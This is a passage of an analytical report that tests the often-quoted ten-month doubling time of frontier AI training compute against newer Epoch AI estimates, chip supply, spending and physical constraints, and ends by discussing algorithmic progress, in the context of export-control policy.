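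Models that set a new record for compute are arguably the most relevant to a question about the frontier, as the authors acknowledge. They advise against fitting a trend to these models, because outliers dominate them. They fitted one anyway, but the results are hard to use. For 2016 to 2022, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, the text of the paper gives a doubling time of one year, but the table beside it gives 8.5 months. Without those two systems, the table gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months that does not contain the estimate. The table's figures suggest somewhat faster growth than a doubling every ten months, but each is based on fewer than ten models.

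*Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, Epoch AI's 2024 update to the study, drops the large-scale category. It defines the frontier as the ten largest models at any given time and finds the faster growth rate in its title.

### The figure in policy writing

*Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a report for the AI Now Institute, cites the result accurately. It gives doubling times of 9.9 months for large-scale models since 2015 and 5.7 months for regular-scale ones, and uses them to argue that demand for compute is growing unsustainably and concentrating power in a few companies. It says that the trend "split in two" in 2015 but omits that the researchers who proposed the split doubted it. It also describes the growth as continuing in late 2023, although the data end in February 2022.

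Scharre writes directly about export controls and cites the 2022 study too, but uses its six-month doubling time for milestone models generally. Scharre's ten months is the doubling time of cost. Confusing it with the seven-month doubling time of compute would matter, because a thousandfold increase in compute takes just under six years at seven months per doubling and more than eight years at ten.

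*Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a short essay, applies figures from the 2022 study outside the period they cover. It takes from the study both the doubling time of nine to ten months and the training compute of the largest models, 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It treats that amount as current in late 2025 and adds one doubling, which gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest models of 2027. Training Grok 4 had already taken about 400 times that much by July 2025.

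Most, but not all, of that error comes from the outdated starting point. If Ruiloba Portilla had counted from February 2022, when the data end, a doubling every 9.9 months would have given about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the start of 2027, still less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4.

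## Testing the figure against other data and definitions

A growth rate is more credible if it stays about the same when researchers change the data or the method. In May 2024 Epoch AI checked the 2022 result this way, using 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the original study. It concluded that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, doubling every five to six months instead of every ten.

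| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 | 7.0 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |
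| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Large-scale models by the 2022 rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 times | 3.4 to 4.0 | 6.4 months |

The slowest central estimate in the table is a doubling every seven months. The slow end of its interval, 8.1 months, is still faster than the ten-month figure, but it falls within the 2022 study's interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. All six rows draw on one database, so comparing them shows only how the choice of models and years affects the result. Any error shared by the underlying compute estimates would be present in all six results.

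### Changing which models count

Epoch AI now counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at release, because outliers and very small models affect this rule less than the 2022 one. Using any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty makes little difference, with growth staying between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

The new definition explains less than half of the drop in doubling time from ten months to five. When Epoch AI applied the 2022 rule to its 2024 data, it found a doubling time of 6.4 months. The rest of the drop comes from the years and models covered. The ten-month line runs from late 2015 to early 2022, so it leaves out the rapid growth of the early 2010s and the much larger language models that came after it.

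Growth within single companies looks similar. Training compute for the largest models grew each year by a factor of 5.3 at OpenAI, 4.9 at Google DeepMind and 7.1 at Meta. This suggests that the overall trend does not depend on new companies arriving with bigger budgets.

The most recent data provide the weakest support for the faster rate. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval corresponds to doubling times from 20 months down to 3.4 months. These data alone cannot rule out a doubling every ten months, so the case against that figure depends on the longer periods.

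### Did growth slow down?

A straight line through the data assumes a single growth rate for the whole period. In *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) argued that growth had slowed for the largest models. Lohn used the same database but kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. A line that bends to a slower rate after about 2017 fitted these models much better than a straight one.

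A better fit proves little by itself, because a line that is free to bend can always get at least as close to the points as a straight one. Both Lohn and Epoch AI therefore used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that charges a line for each extra constant it uses. For a fitted line with normally distributed errors, it is

BIC = n × ln(e) + k × ln(n)

plus a number that is the same for every line. Here n is the number of models, e is the average squared distance between the points and the line, and k is the number of constants that the researcher adjusts to get the best fit. Lower scores are better. A line with one bend needs two more constants than a straight line, the date of the bend and the slope after it. With 100 models, each extra constant adds 4.6 points, so the bend has to cut the average squared error by about 9% to pay for itself.

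The bent line scored 32 points better. Lohn counts a difference of less than 2 points as insignificant and one of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

Epoch AI also found a bend using its own top-ten definition. With the two AlphaGo systems excluded, a bent line fit the data better than a straight one by 21 points. It also fit better in all 1,000 samples that the researchers redrew from the data. The best estimate for the bend's date was January 2018, but the interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019.

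Epoch AI also compared the lines using cross-validation. The researchers split the models into ten groups and measured each line's error on each group after fitting the line to the other nine. The average squared error was 0.53 for the straight line and 0.51 for the bent one, so allowing for a slowdown barely improved the predictions. Among notable models of all sizes, neither test clearly favoured a bend.

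Epoch AI therefore confirmed only part of Lohn's finding. Growth at the frontier probably slowed around 2018, but compute still doubled about every six months afterwards.

The two also explain the slowdown differently. Lohn attributes it to rising costs and diminishing returns, and notes that the gap between GPT releases grew from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000. But compute can still grow quickly when releases are further apart. GPT-4 took about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, equivalent to doubling every 5.5 months between the two releases.

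Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to researchers in the early 2010s having used much less compute than they could have. They could scale up quickly with small clusters of graphics processors until training runs reached about 10^22 FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If that is right, the growth rate would have dropped once and then settled, whereas if cost were the cause, it would more likely have kept falling.

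Later models fit Epoch AI's explanation better. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year from there, the largest run in July 2025 would have used between 4.5 × 10^26 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released that month, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI published its growth rate more than a year before Grok 4 came out, so this comparison tests a forecast, though on only one model.

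### The AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero distort the trend in the 2024 data as they did in the 2022 study. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, which is unusual for a modern AI model. Including both systems lowers the estimate for growth after the bend from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

That lower figure may be too low. Epoch AI describes the line behind it as the best fit, but the appendix contains a better one. Allowing the trend to jump to a new level as well as change slope improves the BIC score by a further 6 points and puts recent growth at 4.35 times a year, or a doubling every 5.7 months. A jump suits these data because compute fell sharply after AlphaGo Zero.

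The two systems may not be outliers. The data behind Epoch AI's current trend for notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the 2022 value, and AlphaGo Master at about half of that new value. The new figures would make sense if they exclude the simulated games. On these figures, AlphaGo Zero used about a tenth as much compute as GNMT, a translation system that Google had published a year earlier. The ten-month trend depended partly on two values that Epoch AI has since cut by a factor of several hundred.

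### Language models and the current estimate

Language models are the most relevant group for this dispute. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, doubling every 3.7 months. That rate can mislead because, according to Epoch AI, much of it came from catching up. Language models started small and reached the overall frontier around 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared. Growth for the ten largest language models then slowed to a factor of about 5 a year, although Epoch AI thought the data were also consistent with 7.

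Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate is also growth of 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. It is now based on the five largest language models instead of ten. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which converts to a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months.

The data behind this estimate are probably older than its date suggests. Epoch AI also reports that compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, from early 2020 to late 2025. By November 2026, compute growing at the same rate would have increased more than 50,000-fold. The newest model in Epoch AI's list of notable models with known compute is from September 2025.

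### A forecast test

Extending a trend beyond its data gives a more demanding check. The 2022 study's line for large-scale models ends in early 2022 at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Grok 4 came out 41 months after February 2022, so the projection for a doubling time of T months is

C = 8 × 10^23 × 2^(41/T)

The results for several doubling times can then be compared with the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4:

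| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Projection for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI's 2018 analysis | 3.4 × 10^27 | 7 times too high |
| 5.2 months | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 times too low |
| 5.6 months | 2022 study, all models since 2010 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4 times too low |
| 7.7 months | 2022 study, large-scale, fast end of interval | 3.2 × 10^25 | 16 times too low |
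| 9.9 months | 2022 study, large-scale, central estimate | 1.4 × 10^25 | 35 times too low |
| 17.1 months | 2022 study, large-scale, slow end of interval | 4.2 × 10^24 | 120 times too low |

The ten-month figure gives a projection that is far too low. Even at the fast end of its interval, the projection is 16 times too low, and at 9.9 months the error is larger than the widest error band Epoch AI uses for a single model.

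The 5.2-month projection is within a factor of three, but researchers calculated that rate from data that include recent models. The 5.6-month rate is a fairer test because it was already in the 2022 study, as the growth rate for all 98 of the study's models released since 2010. It would have predicted Grok 4's compute to within a factor of four. In 2022, someone forecasting the largest training runs would have done better to use the trend for all models than the one for large models.

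### Why one record is a weak test

This comparison is somewhat biased against the ten-month trend, because a fitted line describes the middle of a group and the largest model of the day usually lies above it. Comparing one record with another is fairer, and the faster rate still fits better, though by a smaller margin. In Epoch AI's current data, the largest model at the start of 2022 was Google's FLAN 137B, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2021. From there, doubling every 9.9 months gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP for July 2025, a tenth of the actual figure, and doubling every 5.2 months gives 9.5 × 10^26, about twice the actual figure.

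Estimates for individual models also vary. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in its list of notable models and at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

A more basic problem is that a record can depend on one company's decision. xAI chose to train a very large model, and most of its competitors did not. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Over that period, compute would have grown about 55-fold if it had doubled every 5.2 months, and about eightfold even if it had doubled every ten months. The largest models were also no longer necessarily the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best models from other companies.

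Repeating the test with OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, reverses the result. For that month, a 9.9-month doubling time gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a 5.2-month doubling time gives 2.2 × 10^26. If GPT-5's pretraining was on the scale of GPT-4o's, the whole run took roughly 1 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP. The slower projection falls within that range, while the faster one is more than twice the top of it. The slower one may be right only by luck, because no trend line could have captured the reason GPT-5 was small. According to Epoch AI, new post-training methods had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

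Extrapolating from OpenAI's earlier models would have been even less accurate. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another such step would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run half that size would have needed at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time, and also needed chips to run its existing models and test new ideas.

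Grok 4 supports the export-control argument's premise that the largest training runs grow fast, and faster than the ten-month figure implies. But GPT-5 shows that a developer could match or beat the best existing models without keeping up with that growth, though Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

It is still unclear from public data whether growth resumed. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run then, though larger ones may have been missed because too few details were published.

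Counting all models above a fixed level of training compute is a better test than tracking the single largest model, because one company's decision affects the result less. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. By extending current trends, it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The list published with its notable-models trend contains three, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, but ends in September 2025. A count can also include only models whose compute someone has been able to estimate, so a low total in January 2027 would be hard to interpret.

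### A checklist for any quoted doubling time

A reader who meets a doubling time in a policy paper can learn most of what matters by asking four questions.

- **Which models?** The same word can refer to different groups. In the 2022 study, "large-scale" meant far above other models of the time. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, it means any model above 10^23 FLOP, a fixed level that GPT-3 passed in 2020. "Notable" models include many small ones, which may have been highly cited or widely used.
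- **Which years?** Before GPT-3 came out, the data since 2010 showed growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models, according to Epoch AI. Starting from GPT-3, those two rates would have put GPT-4 anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The later estimate of 2 × 10^25 lies between them.
- **Which outliers?** It helps to know whether the authors left out any unusual systems, and what the result would have been with them.
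- **What interval?** A central estimate from a handful of models means little. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, growth comes out at 10.9 times a year, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6. Intervals also come in different widths, and a 95% interval is wider than a 90% one from the same data.

The answers for the two figures that readers are most likely to meet are quite different:

| Question | Ten-month figure | 5.2-month figure |
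|---|---|---|
| Which models? | 16 large-scale models, by the 2022 rule | The five largest language models |
| Which years? | September 2015 to early 2022 | From 2020, probably to about late 2025 |
| Which outliers? | Includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero at their old, high values | Contains no game-playing systems |
| What interval? | 7.7 to 17.1 months (95%) | 4.6 to 6.0 months (90%) |

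## Comparing the growth of training runs, chips and spending

The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled faster than every nine or ten months in recent years. Sales of AI chips, the speed of the leading computing clusters and, on older estimates, the cost of the largest runs have each doubled roughly every nine or ten months. Someone who mistakes one of these for training compute may wrongly think the 2022 estimate has been confirmed.

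The main source on clusters is a dataset of about 500 systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures growth among the 57 that were in the world's top ten when they began operating. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculates the cost of a final training run by adding the cost of its energy to the share of the hardware's value it uses up. By that measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million.

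| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Cost of the largest runs | current estimate | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
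| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Cost of the largest runs | since 2016 | 2.4 times | 9.5 months | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* |
| Installed computing power of Nvidia chips | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months | Epoch AI, early 2025 |
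| Cost of the largest runs | as of 2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months | Scharre |
| Hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.9 times | 13 months | Pilz and colleagues |

Cost grows more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying that by the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. Scharre's doubling times of ten months for cost and seven for compute imply a similar gain of 1.4 times a year.

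Growth figures for chip supply depend on whether they count new sales or all installed chips. The two grow at the same rate only if sales growth has been steady for some time, which it has not. Quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, that the total capacity of all makers' chips had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, is higher because it includes the 2023 surge.

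Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Single quarters can be misleading in either direction. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

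### What makes training runs grow

The chip-hour method multiplies the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of the run and utilisation. Growth in training compute is therefore the product of growth in these four factors. Epoch AI estimated each of them from 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time:

| Factor | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
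| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Utilisation | about 1.1 times | 1.0 to 1.2 |

Among the ten largest models, the number of chips accounts for about two-fifths of the growth in training compute, the length of runs for a third and faster chips for roughly a quarter. Among the five largest, the number of chips accounts for nearly half. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the sum of the logarithms for all three factors. This calculation leaves out utilisation, for which Epoch AI had only 22 estimates.

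The first three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly. The shortfall comes mostly from missing data, since developers often disclose one factor and not the others. For models with data on all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. The sample also leaves out models that developers made by fine-tuning existing ones, so it describes pretraining better than later phases of training.

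Data on clusters lead to much the same result. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading company-owned clusters grew 3.0 times a year, measured in each chip's fastest number format. The length of training runs grew 1.4 times a year, and multiplying the two rates gives growth in training compute of 4.2 times a year. Training compute can therefore double every six months while cluster speed doubles every eight or nine, because runs are also getting longer.

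### How runs can outgrow the supply of chips

Training compute has grown about twice as fast per year as the supply of chips. That is possible for a while because even the largest run uses a tiny part of the world's computing power. Let K be the combined peak speed of all AI chips in operation, f the share of that speed the run occupies, T its length and u its utilisation. Then

C = f × K × T × u

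If C grows by a factor of 5 a year and K by a factor of 2.5, the product of run length, utilisation and the share of chips has to double every year. With run length growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and utilisation constant, the share of chips has to grow by a factor of 1.43 a year.

How long this can continue depends on how much of the world's AI compute a frontier training run already uses. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running all 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster for 51 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, triple the number a year earlier. That suggests about 9 million in the middle of 2025, enough to supply 81 billion H100-hours in a year. Training Grok 4 used about 0.3% of that.

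If the largest run's share of a year's computing doubles annually from a starting share s, the number of years until it reaches a ceiling m is

t = log₂ (m / s)

The ceiling matters more than the formula. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It divided its compute about evenly between research and development on one side and serving users on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company of that size, with 12.5% of the world's compute, gives these results:

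| Ceiling for the largest run | Share of a year's AI compute | Reached after | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the company's R&D compute | 0.6% | 1 year | mid-2026 |
| All of its R&D compute | 6% | 4.4 years | late 2029 |
| All of its compute | 12.5% | 5.4 years | late 2030 |
| All AI compute in the world | 100% | 8.4 years | late 2033 |

The top row uses roughly the share of R&D spending that went to OpenAI's final runs in 2024. On that assumption, runs could have grown faster than chip supply for only about one year after Grok 4. To continue for longer, the company would have to move chips from experiments to final runs, take chips away from serving users or obtain a larger share of the world's supply. The dates are rough, because a threefold error in the starting share would move them all by 19 months.

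Leading companies have been increasing their share of the supply. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how long it takes to switch on new chips. The world total was 16 million H100-equivalents if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. Google's and Meta's AI labs probably used another 15%. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the recommender systems behind social media feeds.

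OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, rising from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

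Companies also need chips to serve users, which leaves fewer for training. OpenAI used a smaller share of its compute for R&D in 2025 than in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Setting chips aside for a long training run means giving up more revenue when a company could earn money from every chip by renting it out or using it to answer questions.

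### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though it had far more computing power by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, this was because the techniques that produced reasoning models had made post-training a better investment. With those techniques, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because so little compute had gone into post-training before.

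Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling the post-training adds $4 million. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could match the original model's performance after $20 million of pretraining, which cuts the cost of the final run by about nine-tenths. These savings are rough estimates and vary with the test used to measure performance.

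Applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself would have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the experimental compute. In reinforcement learning, a larger model takes longer and costs more on each attempt at a task. Engineers also have to design the tasks and test the training methods before they commit to a large run. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

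A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

The saving came from a one-time imbalance between the two phases. While post-training takes 1% of the compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that post-training compute could not keep growing at its pace for much more than a year, after which growth in total training compute would probably resume. It said a shortage of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent that growth from resuming.

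### What is known about 2026

That year has passed, but in mid-2026 Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, so estimates for individual models do not show whether growth resumed.

Data on buildings are better, because satellite images and permits reveal what companies do not announce. They can show whether a run on the fivefold trend, which would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, was physically possible. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 690,000 H100-equivalents in late March 2026, the largest in the world at the time. Ninety days at 40% utilisation would yield

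690,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP

A developer could therefore have come close to the trend, but only by giving the world's largest site to a single run for three months. Using several sites would have made it easier. According to Pilz and colleagues, Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

Spending data are consistent with either outcome. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold at OpenAI. Those sums cover experiments and serving users as well as final training runs, so they show that the companies' need for chips is growing rapidly, but not how large any one model is.

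### What could slow the growth

**Run length.** The length of the largest language models' training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects this to end soon. A developer who starts earlier gets more computing time before a given release date, but has to use older chips and methods. Suppose that methods improve 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times, Epoch AI's central estimates, so that together they improve 4.05 times. A run of T years then delivers effective compute proportional to

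T × 4.05^(−T)

This is greatest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest worthwhile run is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months. On current trends, runs would reach that length in May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. A developer could compensate by using more chips at once, if it could get them.

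**Construction.** Larger computing projects take longer to prepare. Epoch AI estimated the delay at different levels of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
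| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Investors are unlikely to pay for a new generation of models before they see what the previous one earns. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies could give them a larger share of their existing compute.

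So far the largest sites have grown faster than this reasoning suggested. When Epoch AI made the estimate, it cited late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site. It now expects Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would still be slower than the recent doubling every seven months. The largest site in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so growing from there to Hyperion's planned size would mean doubling every 11 months. Plans may slip, or other companies may announce larger sites.

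The leading clusters' demand for power doubled every year between 2019 and early 2025, because their computing performance grew faster than their energy efficiency, which improved 1.34 times a year. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster will need 9 gigawatts in 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors and 30 times what Colossus needed in March 2025. They consider power the most likely constraint on a single site, and expect companies to respond by spreading training runs across several sites.

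Their projection has been too cautious so far. It put the leading cluster at 1 million H100-equivalents in June 2027, but Colossus 2 had already passed that size by November 2026. However, data-centre capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 6 gigawatts a year later, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited in the Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026).

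The big cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, or 1.7-fold. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives about 2.5-fold, the current annual growth in chip supply. Growth in computing power therefore depends on spending that cannot rise this quickly forever. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find other investors.

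The cost of single runs leads to the same difficulty. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5 times a year from there, it would reach about $260 billion by mid-2030, more than the $200 billion that Pilz and colleagues project for all the hardware in that year's leading cluster. At the older growth rate of 2.4 times a year, it would reach $40 billion.

### Whether ten months could describe the future

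A run can outgrow the supply of chips only while it lasts longer than its predecessors or takes a larger share of the world's chips. As these sources of growth run out, the growth rate falls:

| What still grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply, run length and the run's share of chips | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Chip supply and the run's share of chips | 3.6 times | 6.5 months |
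| Chip supply | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Performance per dollar, with flat spending on chips | 1.5 times | 21 months |

A doubling time near ten months is therefore a reasonable forecast once the largest training runs stop getting longer and stop using a larger share of companies' chips. Run length will probably stop rising first, around 2027. The share of chips could keep rising until about 2030 if companies gave these runs most of their research compute, but growth would slow sooner if they kept using most of it for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024. The slowdown may already have begun, since no known run has used more compute than Grok 4's.

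The forecast also requires spending to keep rising by about 70% a year. If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would keep growing for some years as new chips added to the existing ones, but its growth would eventually fall well below a doubling every ten months. Spending would have to more than triple every year to restore fivefold growth from chip supply alone. Epoch AI thinks even fourfold growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

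The 2022 estimate was still wrong about the years since its publication, when the largest runs grew considerably faster than it estimated. It also can't support a forecast of slower growth, because its ten-month doubling time was based on a few Go programs and early language models, not on the supply of chips. A forecast that training compute will double every ten months from now on needs evidence about chip production, construction and investment.

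## Measuring how fast a given ability gets cheaper to train

Better methods keep lowering the amount of compute needed to achieve a particular result. Growth in the largest training runs does not measure this decline, because it reflects how much compute developers choose to use. How far the decline weakens the case for export controls depends on how fast it happens and whether developers with few chips benefit as much as those with many.

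### How loss falls with compute

A language model's loss measures its prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over all the tokens in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

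Loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, sets out. It cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so a fuller version of the scaling law includes a floor:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Estimates of b vary with the data and with how the text is split into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured b of 0.093 for small models and cites an earlier study that found 0.154.

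Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute if b is 0.093, and 90 times as much if b is 0.154. Depending on b, each halving takes three to five years if compute doubles every 5.2 months, and five to nine years if it doubles every ten months.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Better methods shorten that wait. Researchers express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a given score and a new one needs 10^22, the gain is tenfold.

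Estimating this rate requires each model's training compute, performance and release date. The simplest approach is to pick a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. If that figure fell from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP in two years, the requirement fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, halving about every seven months. Few models reach any given score, so these trend lines are often fitted to a handful of points.

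The other approach fits all the models at once. In a simple version, methods make compute g times as effective each year, and the scaling law becomes

log (L − E) = log a − b × log C − b × t × log g

where t is the number of years since a base year. Models of different sizes from the same date show how much compute matters, which gives b. Models of the same size from different dates show how much the date matters, which gives b × log g. Dividing the second by the first gives log g. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that capital and labour leave unexplained, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

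The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted scaling laws to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement in models than better methods did.

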